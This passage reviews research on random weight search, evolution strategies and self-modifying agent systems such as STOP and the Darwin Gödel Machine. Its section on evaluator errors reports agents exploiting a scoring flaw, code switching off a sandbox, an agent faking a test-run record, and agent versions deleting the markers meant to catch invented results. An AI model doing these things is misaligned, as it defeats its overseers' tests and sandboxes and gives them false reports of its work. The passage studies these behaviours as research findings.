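A system that improves itself by changing its weights would normally end up with one new version, so the best single copy matters more here than the vote. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, using Gan and Isola's results for the 1.5-billion Qwen model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the original model scored 43.2%, the best single copy 48.5% and the vote of 50 copies 59.7%. On GSM8K, the scores were 58.8%, 67.9% and 76.4%. The best single copy therefore achieved about a third of the vote's gain on MATH-500 and about half on GSM8K.

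Gan and Isola kept most of the gain in a single model by training it on the answers of the 50 copies. This model reached 74.9% on GSM8K, with about 2% more computation. But this step is ordinary, directed training, so random search produced only part of the result.

One reason a single selected copy performs weakly is that a search through thousands of candidates tends to pick one that scored well by luck. Cendra and colleagues compared how 200 changed models from one GSM8K search scored on the selection questions and on new ones. In the lower three quarters of the ranking, models that scored higher on the selection questions also scored higher on the new ones. In the top quarter, the selection score rose from about 80% to 88%, but the score on new questions stayed at about 68%. Selecting on 1,000 questions instead of 200 raised the worst of nine runs from about 68.2% to 70.6%, and the best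 from 71.0% to 73.5%.

Cendra and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, a directed search that uses the scores of earlier trials to predict which change is worth trying next. With 200 trials, it found single models about as good as those RandOpt found with 1,000. It didn't help on MATH-500, where there were no improvements to find. It achieved the highest selection scores there, but the models it chose did worse on new problems than the original model.

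One of its ten runs on Countdown with the 3-billion-parameter model reached 34.5%, while the average was 19.7%. Later runs never found that region again, even when they searched the same set of directions. Very good versions may therefore exist near a model but be too rare for a search to find reliably.

A second limit is that improvements are often specific to one task. Gan and Isola tested 500 changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and ordering the sentences of a story. Changes that helped most with one task often hurt others, and this specialisation increased with model size. If a change had a 60% chance of doing no harm on each task, independently of the others, only about 3% of changes would do no harm on all seven. The share of changes that bring general improvement could therefore be far smaller than the share that improve any one task.

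Some of the gains also had little to do with ability. For the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, Gan and Isola traced 19.0 points of RandOpt's improvement to answer formatting and 12.3 to solving problems that the original model had got wrong. In the formatting cases, the original model had solved the problem but hadn't put the answer where the scoring program could read it. A large part of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from formatting.

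### The challenge from frozen models

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced large gains with RandOpt and then asked which weights had to change. With OLMo-3 on Countdown, adding noise to all the weights raised the score from 66.6% to 90.8%. A language model processes text through a series of similar blocks, and adding noise to a single component of the first block recovered at least 85% of that gain.

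Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged. To write each word or piece of a word, a language model gives a score to every item in its vocabulary. For each copy of the model, they added a random number to each item's score and kept those numbers the same for all questions, so each copy consistently favored some words over others. They selected the best 50 copies and took a vote, as RandOpt does.

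The results for OLMo-3 on MATH-500 include searches of different sizes, which are easy to confuse. The last column gives the result of a vote among 50 randomly varied answers from the original model, with no selection.

| Copies tried | Original model (%) | Random weight changes (%) | Random output biases (%) | Plain vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for each method | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
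| 5,000 for weights, 1,000 for biases | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| 5,000 for each method, shorter answers | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |

With equal budgets, the biases lead by 6.6 points at 1,000 copies and by 2.7 at 5,000, though chance could explain the second lead. The 0.6-point lead in the middle row is between two searches of different sizes, one five times as large as the other. With 5,000 copies for each method, the biases were clearly better in three of 28 combinations of model and task, clearly worse in three, and not clearly different in the other 22. Random biases therefore do about as well as random weight changes, with little evidence that they do better in general.

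A plain vote, with no weight changes or selection, produced most of the improvement for OLMo-3 on MATH-500. Selection mattered more for weaker models. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 12.5% on its own, 24.9% with a plain vote, 33.2% with selected weight changes and 40.4% with selected biases.

A high score after selection can also come from a trivial strategy. In the chemistry task, the model sorts reactions into ten classes. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 6.3%, and both kinds of random change raised its score to 31.9%, the same score it would get by always naming the most common class.

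### What survives of the claim about density

Solution density counts individual changed models without any vote, so the results with frozen models don't contradict Gan and Isola's measurements. They do weaken the interpretation that a large model is surrounded by experts in weight space, because RandOpt's success was part of the evidence for it, and Dufour and colleagues obtained the same success without changing any weights.

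On Countdown, the best individual copy of OLMo-3 beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 on new ones. In another check with 200 new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. Random changes did no harm on average there, and choosing the best copies added almost no benefit. The copies' lead over the original is only three or four questions, so it may be luck.

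A fixed bias on the outputs is also a lasting undirected change if the system keeps it, so the experiments with frozen models are another case of random search raising a score, with far fewer numbers to change. They cast doubt on whether the successful changes make a model better at reasoning. For the density claim, there is good evidence that larger models withstand more random change and that some of these changes improve performance on a particular test, but only weak evidence that many of them produce a substantially more capable model. However, Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured the highest densities at 32 billion.

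In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer an explanation of why helpful changes are common in some models. They trained one list of numbers for each layer of a network and added it to the layer's internal signals, using the same list for every question. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a standard method that trains millions of weights. In their view, the original model can already do most of these tasks and only needs to be put into the right state. A random change helps when it happens to do this, which is more likely if many different changes work.

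To test this, they made 300 random changes to each model, kept the best 20 and checked those on new questions. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 changes still helped in 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of the changes did. The researchers then tried nine other behaviours, such as following a given style of answer or applying a simple rule to the input. For each behaviour, they had measured how far they could turn or rescale the trained push before it stopped working. Random search never succeeded in the quarter of cases with the least room for error, and it succeeded in 17% of cases in the quarter with the most.

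In the same study, Gröger and colleagues tested when this readiness appears by applying their method to saved versions of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, from different stages of its training. After the model had trained on 9 billion words or word pieces, the push raised its accuracy at classifying texts from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the model with the push did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had trained on more than 105 billion. The model's size stayed the same throughout, so each skill seems to have its own threshold, which depends on what the model has learned.

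Even where good versions are common, a search may not find them efficiently. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař restricted the search to combinations of a few directions and compared it with a wider search on the same budget. The restricted search did better on two sets of Countdown problems and worse on two others. The outcome also depended on how the method selected its final model, so the test doesn't show that a few special directions make the search reliably more efficient.

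### Evolution strategies

RandOpt tries each change once and builds nothing on top of it. Evolution strategies also start from random changes, but they combine the results into a small step and repeat the process from the new position. Each round makes *N* changed copies of the current model, scores them, and moves the weights by

Δθ = (α/*N*) × (*Z*₁ε₁ + *Z*₂ε₂ + … + *Z*ₙεₙ)

where ε₁ is the random noise in the first copy and α sets the size of the step. *Z*₁ is the first copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A copy with an above-average score pulls the model towards its own noise, and one with a below-average score pushes the model the other way. The proposals are undirected, but the step is directed, because the scores determine where it goes.

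Researchers had used the method on networks with up to a few million weights, often with 10,000 or more copies per round, and most expected it to fail with billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that it works on language models with up to 8 billion weights and only 30 copies per round. The table shows the percentage of Countdown problems solved. For reinforcement learning, it gives the best of three results for each model.

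| Model (billions of weights) | Original | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies won every comparison in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, even though the researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model and used the same evolution strategies settings for all of them. The size of the advantage is less certain, because in Gan and Isola's experiments reinforcement learning raised the smallest Qwen model to 14.8% on Countdown, about the same as the 14.9% it reached with evolution strategies. The larger Qwen models still did much better with evolution strategies on Countdown,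 but on GSM8K the two methods were often close.

Countdown scores also depend on the test set-up. The original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.7% in tests by Qiu and colleagues, 6.7% in tests by Gan and Isola, and 12.5% in tests by Dufour and colleagues. Part of any gain from such low scores may come from learning what the test requires.

### Better models from worse copies

A search that keeps only successful changes stops when every change fails, but evolution strategies can continue. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles for 500 rounds, testing 30 randomly changed copies of the model in each. At the start, a substantial share of the copies scored higher than the current model. Partway through, that share fell to about zero, yet the model kept improving.

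The method can improve the current model even when every randomly changed copy scores lower, because it compares the copies with one another and not with the current model. Suppose the current model scores 80 and four copies score 71, 70, 70 and 69. The noise added to the first copy is slightly better than the noise added to the last. The method takes a small step towards the first copy's noise and away from the last one's, which can raise the score above 80.

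In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes of a given σ all have almost the same length, so they do similar amounts of general damage. They differ mainly in how far each one happens to point in a useful direction. Dailey and colleagues checked this by taking steps of different lengths along the same 300 random directions. Directions that did relatively well with long steps also tended to do relatively well with short ones.

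Averaging then reduces the damage. In a simplified model, the useful part of the averaged step has expected length α regardless of the number of copies, *N*. The irrelevant part has length α√((*d* − 1)/*N*), where *d* is the number of weights. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the irrelevant part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. The step still helps because it is short. In this model, general damage grows with the square of the distance moved, and with the settings in these experiments the averaged step causes about 1/120 of the damage done to a typical copy.

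This explains why 30 copies can be enough. More copies shorten the irrelevant part, but once that part does little harm, shortening it further doesn't help. On the Sudoku task, the gain per round levelled off at about 30 copies. Following only the best of the 30 copies, with its noise scaled down to the length of a normal step, also improved the model but did clearly worse than averaging.

Much smaller changes to the weights produced copies that beat the current model more often, but training progressed more slowly, so the search with the higher hit rate was less efficient. A tiny change flips a few answers almost arbitrarily, and this noise hides the small differences between good and bad directions. For evolution strategies, the relevant hit rate is how often the averaged step beats the current model, and each averaged step takes 30 trials.

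### How many directions matter

These results are less surprising given earlier evidence that a trained model can adapt to a new task without adjusting each of its billions of weights separately. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, worked about as well when the weights could move only within a space of few dimensions. The number of dimensions needed is the task's intrinsic dimension. In a more extreme case that Cendra and colleagues cite, a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K after training that adjusted only 13 numbers.

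Gan and Isola suggest that thickets arise from a few useful directions inside a wide region where most movement is harmless. If so, the number of tries a random search needs depends on those few directions and not on the number of weights, as in Fisher's model.

The number of directions in which movement does damage can't be tiny, though. In the simplified model of Dailey and colleagues, the average copy can fall below the current model by at most √(*r*/2) standard deviations, where *r* is roughly that number. A gap of four standard deviations would require *r* to be at least 32. In the Sudoku experiment, the copies fell several standard deviations below the current model, so damage must come from at least a few dozen directions, which is still far fewer than 7 billion.

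Weight changes that are harmless in one step may become harmful over many. *Hyper-ES* (2026) points out that the irrelevant parts of successive steps add up, so the model can drift far from its starting point while making little progress, which can make training unstable. The paper proposes searching only among directions that already look useful, which makes the random changes partly directed.

Smaller models also seem to need more randomly changed copies per round. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies per round but kept improving with 32 or 64. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, 16 copies worked nearly as well as 64. The smallest model was therefore below the net-gain threshold with 16 copies per round and above it with 32.

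*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a way to estimate the minimum number of trials when the evaluator marks each answer only as right or wrong. It makes copies in pairs, adding random noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. If both score the same, the pair gives no information about which way to move. If a fraction *q* of pairs tie, the chance that all *N* pairs tie is *q*ᴺ, so a 95% chance of at least one informative pair requires

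*N* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *q*

When half of the pairs tie, 5 pairs are enough. The search needs 29 pairs when 90% tie and 299 when 99% tie. A model that fails almost every question will usually fail both with the noise added and with it subtracted, so nearly all its pairs tie. The minimum budget therefore rises steeply as the starting model gets weaker, unless the evaluator gives credit for partial progress.

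## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own code and instructions

In most of these experiments, researchers keep the language model's weights fixed and let the agent change only its scaffold, the code and instructions around the model. The edited agent then makes the next edit, so a good change can make later changes better and a bad one can make them worse.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The earliest clear sign of a net-gain threshold comes from a program that tries to improve its own code. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) defines an improver as a program that takes another program and a way to score it, then uses a language model to look for a version with a higher score. The starting improver asked the model for several new versions and returned the one that scored best.

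An improver is also a program, so it can work on itself. This requires a score for improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues used the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on ordinary problems. Each round then has three steps:

1. The current improver asks the language model for new versions of the improver's code.
2. It runs the new versions on the ordinary problems and scores their solutions.
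3. The version that produced the best solutions becomes the improver for the next round.

The main test problem used strings of ten bits. Each string's label depended on whether certain hidden positions contained an even or odd number of ones, and a few of the labels were wrong. A program had to work out the pattern from labelled examples and predict the correct labels of new strings. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

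Averaged over five runs, GPT-4's improvers got better over the first three rounds. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, the improvers got worse on average. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more, although GPT-3.5 started ahead, with its first improver scoring 65% and GPT-4's scoring 61%. GPT-4 tended to write more complex solutions, such as training a small neural network, and some of these ran out of time.

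GPT-4's gains also carried over to other problems. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver from the fourth round of one run and tested it on five new tasks without further changes. It beat the original improver on all five, by 1.5 to 54 points. The largest gain was on a standard logic puzzle, where the score rose from 21% to 75%.

### Why the weaker models got worse

GPT-3.5 usually proposed reasonable ideas, but its code was often too simple or wrong. It sometimes proposed improving programs by replacing text at random, with a small chance of a replacement on each line. This did little harm to the short programs that solved the test problem but damaged the improver's longer code. For example, if each line has a 2% chance of damage, a 10-line program has an 82% chance of staying intact, while a 60-line program has only a 30% chance.

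Some runs also got stuck. When most proposed improvers made solutions worse, one that accidentally returned its input unchanged could get the best score and be selected, but it could make no further progress. Mixtral's performance declined more slowly because most of its edits were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

GPT-3.5 did find some improvements, so it was not below the capability threshold at every budget. Running the whole process 25 times and keeping the best result would probably have produced a better improver. Performance declined in the average run because each round replaced the old improver with the new one, even if the new one was worse. A system that kept its earlier versions might therefore have improved with the same model.

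These results don't show where the threshold lies. GPT-4 differed from the other two models in size, training and general ability. The experiments included no model of intermediate ability, so performance could change suddenly or gradually as ability increases. The threshold could also depend on the task, the first improver and the number of attempts per round. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a better scaffold and a larger budget might make up for some of a weaker model's limitations.

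### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its earlier versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and rewriting whole files. They tested it on SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Each round works like this:

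1. The system picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 usually reads the record of a task that this agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the more promising agents take longer tests.

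The chance of picking an agent in the first step is proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *s* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working agents already made from it. With no offspring, an agent that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to be the parent as one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, the two are about equally likely. The rule favours good agents but never gives up on a poor one completely.

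After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score on the full set from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench agents had gained tools for viewing and replacing individual lines, and they made several attempts at each task before choosing the best one. Two of the versions leading to the best agent scored lower than the version before them, so a search that accepted only immediate gains would have abandoned that path.

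Most of these changes also helped with another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The changes transferred much less well on Polyglot, where the agent had evolved with OpenAI's smaller o3-mini. There they raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, perhaps because they compensated for weaknesses that the stronger model didn't have.

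### The archive and the editor

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to test which ones mattered. The table gives each run's best score on the smaller sets of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
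| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version in the last row has no archive and doesn't select on score, because each working agent replaces its parent whether or not it is better. Selecting the best agent so far recovers more than half of the lost gain on both benchmarks, so an archive isn't necessary for a large improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar system that builds on its best version, rose from 17% to 53% on another set of SWE-bench tasks.

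The second row shows the results when the improver was kept fixed. The full system scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench and 10 points higher on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself.

One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so the comparison there uses a single run of each version. The Polyglot result seems more reliable because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, and individual runs typically differed from that average by about 2 points. But a higher final score does not show how self-editing helped. Later agents might have made better edits, or they might only have produced working code more often.

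### Whether edits repaired the failures that prompted them

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether its edits were directed at the failures that prompted them. In most rounds, the system had picked the task that prompted the edit at random from all the tasks the parent agent failed. If reading about a failure helps fix it, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed.

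Suppose a parent agent fails 40 tasks and the edited agent solves four of them. If it made no difference which failure o1 read about, that failure would have a 10% chance of being among the four. Adding up these chances over all the edits gives the expected number of repairs if the edits were not directed at the failures o1 read about. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück used a similar idea in a 1943 experiment to test whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

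Of 145 edits in six runs, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for those failures and 11.6% for the parent's other failures. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that reading about a failure made its repair less likely. But the test had about an 89% chance of detecting an increase of 8 percentage points in the repair rate, had there been one. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 edits repaired its target.

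Edits made after reading about a failed task also didn't repair detectably more tasks in the same programming language, or from the same software project, than expected by chance. In the SWE-bench runs, the system sometimes assigned a goal written by its designers, such as avoiding empty answers. Edits with these goals raised the score by an average of 0.34 points, compared with 0.33 for edits based on o1's diagnosis.

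The system's design explains part of this. o1 had instructions to propose a general improvement, and the agent that wrote the code never saw the failure. Early in the main run, three different failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, a tool for editing a range of lines.

A general repair would not count as directed, because it helps with other failures as much as with the one that prompted it. Directedness would also be close to zero if most failures came from the language model's limits, which no change to the scaffold could target. About 17% of failures in the main run showed a clear sign of a scaffold problem, such as an empty answer, and others may have had less obvious causes in the scaffold. The test therefore shows that which failure prompted an edit had no detectable effect on which failures were repaired, but it does not show that the edits or diagnoses were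 useless.

### Selection among edits with no average benefit

A typical edit in the main run repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average change in score per edit was a gain of 1.1 points in the main run, a loss of 0.7 when the original agent made every edit, and a gain of 0.1 without an archive. The effects of single edits varied much more than these averages, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points in the main run after allowing for noise in the test.

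Rong He used a simulation to test whether selection could have produced the rise to 50% even if the edits had no benefit on average. Each simulated edit had a random true effect, with a mean of zero and about the same spread as in the real run. Some edits failed to produce a working agent, the test had random error, and the system chose parents by its usual rule. The table compares 2,000 simulated runs of each version with the real run.

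| Version | Best real score (%) | Median best simulated score (%) | Middle 90% of simulated runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50 | 51 | 37–65 |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39 | 44 | 31–59 |
| No archive | 23 | 24 | 23–27 |

Selection alone can therefore account for the results, because the best of many random changes can be good even when the average one isn't. The simulation took the spread of effects and the share of working agents from the real runs, so it isn't an independent prediction and shows only that edits with no average benefit would have been enough to produce the results. It also shows how much luck can affect a single run, since the ranges for the first two versions overlap widely. An 11-point difference between one run of each is therefore weak evidence that self-editing helped on SWE-bench.

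A capable model proposed each edit and another wrote it. The edits added working tools and procedures, which random changes to lines of code would practically never do. The models knew a great deal about what helps coding agents in general, even if the particular failure added little. The edits were therefore directed in the broad sense, and *k*, the factor by which proposals beat random ones, was probably very large.

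The hit rate was also high. If score changes from working edits had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, about 22% of those edits would gain at least 5 points. About half of all attempts in the main run produced a working agent, so roughly one attempt in nine would gain that much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were well above the budget threshold for a search of 80 rounds, although the average edit produced almost no gain.

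### Viability under self-editing

The clearest benefit of self-editing in the logs was that more attempts produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts did so when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit (Zhang and colleagues report 51.3% and 32.5%). On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%.

The gap on SWE-bench developed during the search. Viability rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second when agents edited themselves, but fell from 42% to 23% when the original agent did the editing. The descendants seem to have become harder for the original agent to edit as they changed, while they had better tools for editing their own code.

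Higher viability leaves more working agents to select from, about 39 in 80 attempts instead of 26. The simulations of the two versions used these different viability rates and nearly the same spread of effects, and their median best scores differed by 7 points. Viability might therefore explain much of the advantage of self-editing.

Rong He found no sign that the average effect of an edit increased with the quality of the agent that made it. The average fell by about 2.1 points over ten generations, which fits a shrinking stock of easy improvements. Self-editing did make agents better at producing working agents, but this gain can't continue for long because viability, the share of attempts that produce a working agent, cannot exceed 100%. Starting from 43%, a perfect editor would produce at most 2.3 times as many working agents per attempt.

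### Controlled experiments with small models

A model that sees one of its mistakes can revise its instructions to correct it. Rong He gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, a short set of instructions for answering 180 reasoning questions. The same model then revised the instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong, along with its own answer and the correct one. Of 27 working revisions, 14 led the model to answer that question correctly, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

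These revisions still lowered the overall score. In a second version of the experiment, Rong He first added three faulty rules to the instructions, including one to round every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. Revising these instructions usually helped.

| Starting instructions | Failures repaired, on average | Correct answers broken, on average | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
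| Sound | 10 of 37 | 44 of 143 | −19.0 |
| With faulty rules | 21 of 84 | 11 of 96 | +5.4 |

The same model was above the net-gain threshold when it revised the faulty instructions and below it when it revised the sound ones. The faulty instructions had obvious problems to fix, and most revisions left the rest of the text alone. The sound instructions had no obvious problems, so the model often rewrote everything, including a line that kept answers short and in the right format. More than half of the broken answers were in the wrong format, ran too long or had no final answer line. More lenient scoring roughly halved the loss.

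Even when revisions lowered the score, feedback made the loss much smaller. Revising the sound instructions lowered the score by 35.4 points when the model saw no failure, almost twice as much as when it saw one.

A second study used an analysis plan written in advance and protected the answer format from editing. It compared revisions made after seeing the target failure with those made after seeing another failure in the same category. Seeing the target failure raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by a statistically insignificant 7 points for Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of similar size.

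Rong He then let Qwen3-4B revise its instructions eight times in a row, keeping a revision only if the score on a separate set of questions didn't fall. When the original instructions contained one faulty rule, accuracy on new questions rose by 14.5 points, mainly because the model removed the rule, but it rose by only 0.4 points when the original instructions were sound. Protecting the format and checking each revision had removed most of the damage, but the model found almost nothing to improve in the sound instructions.

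The second study also included an agent that wrote short programs to answer questions about a shop's orders. The experimenter told the editor which part of the code to change. The editor repaired the target failure in 56% of cases after seeing that failure, 54% after seeing a similar one, and 17% after seeing a different type. The feedback clearly mattered, but comparing only the first two rates would show no directedness, because the similar failures shared a cause.

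### Errors in the evaluator

An agent that rewrites its own code can raise its score by exploiting mistakes in the test. In one experiment by Zelikman and colleagues, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring formula gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%. They also asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for 10,000 improvements each and checked how often the new code switched off a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. Code from GPT-4, the more capable model, did so in 0.42% of cases, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5.

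Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' summary of the project, describes an agent that wrote a fake record of running its tests. It later read the record and treated its changes as tested. The researchers then rewarded versions that didn't invent tool results. Some versions solved the problem, but others removed the markers they used to detect invented results, and one of these got a perfect score.

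The researchers could find these cases because the archive records every change. In a longer search with less supervision, such changes could accumulate, and the score would keep rising while the agent got no better. Some later systems also change part of the evaluator. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent and uses the reviewer's judgement before the full test.

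### Judging agents by their descendants

An agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) therefore scores each agent by the combined results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem behind this idea. Under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine without proving anything.

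Suppose one agent solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 40 of 100, while another solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 60 of 100. If the two had equally many offspring, the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually favour the second, whose clade (the agent plus its descendants) has solved 64 of 110 tasks, compared with 46 for the first agent's clade. It chooses partly at random, and more so when it has few results.

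Wang's model of recursive search used a similar score but computed it perfectly in advance, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate its score from a limited number of tests. A clade can score well because its members inherited a good design, even if none of them improved on it. In Rong He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine, about two thirds of a difference in score between parents carried over to their offspring.

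### Giving the editor more evidence

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept Huxley's method of choosing parents, which does not improve the edits themselves, but gave the editor more to compare. The editor sees either how one agent did on two different tasks or how two agents from different branches did on the same task. If one of the two agents succeeded, the other can look for what it did differently. In one case, an agent had learned to treat a task's tests as an exact specification, and an agent on another branch picked up the habit through such a comparison.

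Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show why comparing failures could help locate a fault. Suppose an agent has 100 features, each task depends on five of them, and one of the five is faulty. A single failure leaves five possible causes, so a random pick among them is right 20% of the time. If a second task fails because of the same fault, the faulty feature must be one that both tasks need. On average there are about 1.16 of these, and a random pick among them is right more than 85% of the time. The advantage disappears if the two failures have different causes.

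The comparison used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same budget of 24 edits and 200 test attempts for both systems. Each benchmark had 60 tasks.

| Benchmark | Original agent (%) | Huxley (%) | Mendel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |

The Mendel agent's Polyglot score held up on the full set, where it solved 210 of 225 tasks. On the smaller set, the system scored 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons across branches. The 5-point lead on SWE-bench amounts to only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeat runs. The Polyglot result is better evidence that an editor can use comparisons, even though the Darwin Gödel Machine got no detectable benefit from the particular failure it chose.

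Scores from different systems aren't directly comparable when the underlying models differ. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using a model other than Qwen3.6, scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. That is below the 68.3% Qwen3.6 reached before any self-modification.

### Diagnosis and coding skill

An agent that improves its own code has to diagnose a problem and then write a fix. Liu and colleagues argue that diagnosis matters more than coding skill. They repeated the SWE-bench experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is larger than Qwen3.6 and trained for programming but weaker at general reasoning. With the Mendel method, it gained 8.4 points, from 33.3% to 41.7%, while Qwen3.6 gained 10.0 points.

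This evidence is thin because the gains differ by only about one task in 60 and the models started from very different scores. The gap looks larger as a share of failures eliminated, at 32% for Qwen3.6 and 13% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, but a stronger agent's failures may not be as easy or hard to fix as a weaker one's. The comparison also doesn't separate diagnosis from coding, because Qwen3.6 was the better programmer on some tests. It solved twice as many SWE-bench tasks before any edits, and Liu and colleagues report a 21-point lead for it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The paper also gives two final scores for Qwen3.6, 78.3% in the tables and 61.7% in part of the discussion.

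Rong He's experiments show more directly how a wrong diagnosis can block an improvement. One faulty rule required Qwen3-4B to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". Seven of the model's 12 diagnoses mentioned this rule, but six of those attributed the error to a failure to follow it. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. When the rounding rule was at fault, five of six diagnoses correctly identified the use of that rule as the cause, and all five revisions fixed it. Both faults could be fixed with a small change to the text, so difficulty in writing the change doesn't explain the failures.

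The agent that answered questions about a shop also improved more when the experimenter pointed the editor to the relevant part of the code. Its accuracy on new questions rose by 11.2 points, compared with 4.4 points when the editor could rewrite everything. Restricting the edit may have helped in other ways, but the model's coding skill was the same in both cases, so diagnosis can be the main obstacle for small models. It is an open question whether this is also true of the strongest models, which are much better at both diagnosis and coding.

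### Deciding when to stop

An agent that controls its own modification also has to decide when to stop. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted new versions and tested them in conversations. It then either adopted a version or declared it had finished. Each model did three runs with no assigned goal, three with the goal of making itself happier, and three with the goal of becoming better in whatever way it chose.

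In every run, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared that they had finished, Opus typically within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended another GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model was still adding material to its prompt. The model generally affected stopping more than the goal did, although Grok-4 tended to stop under the first two goals and continue under the third.

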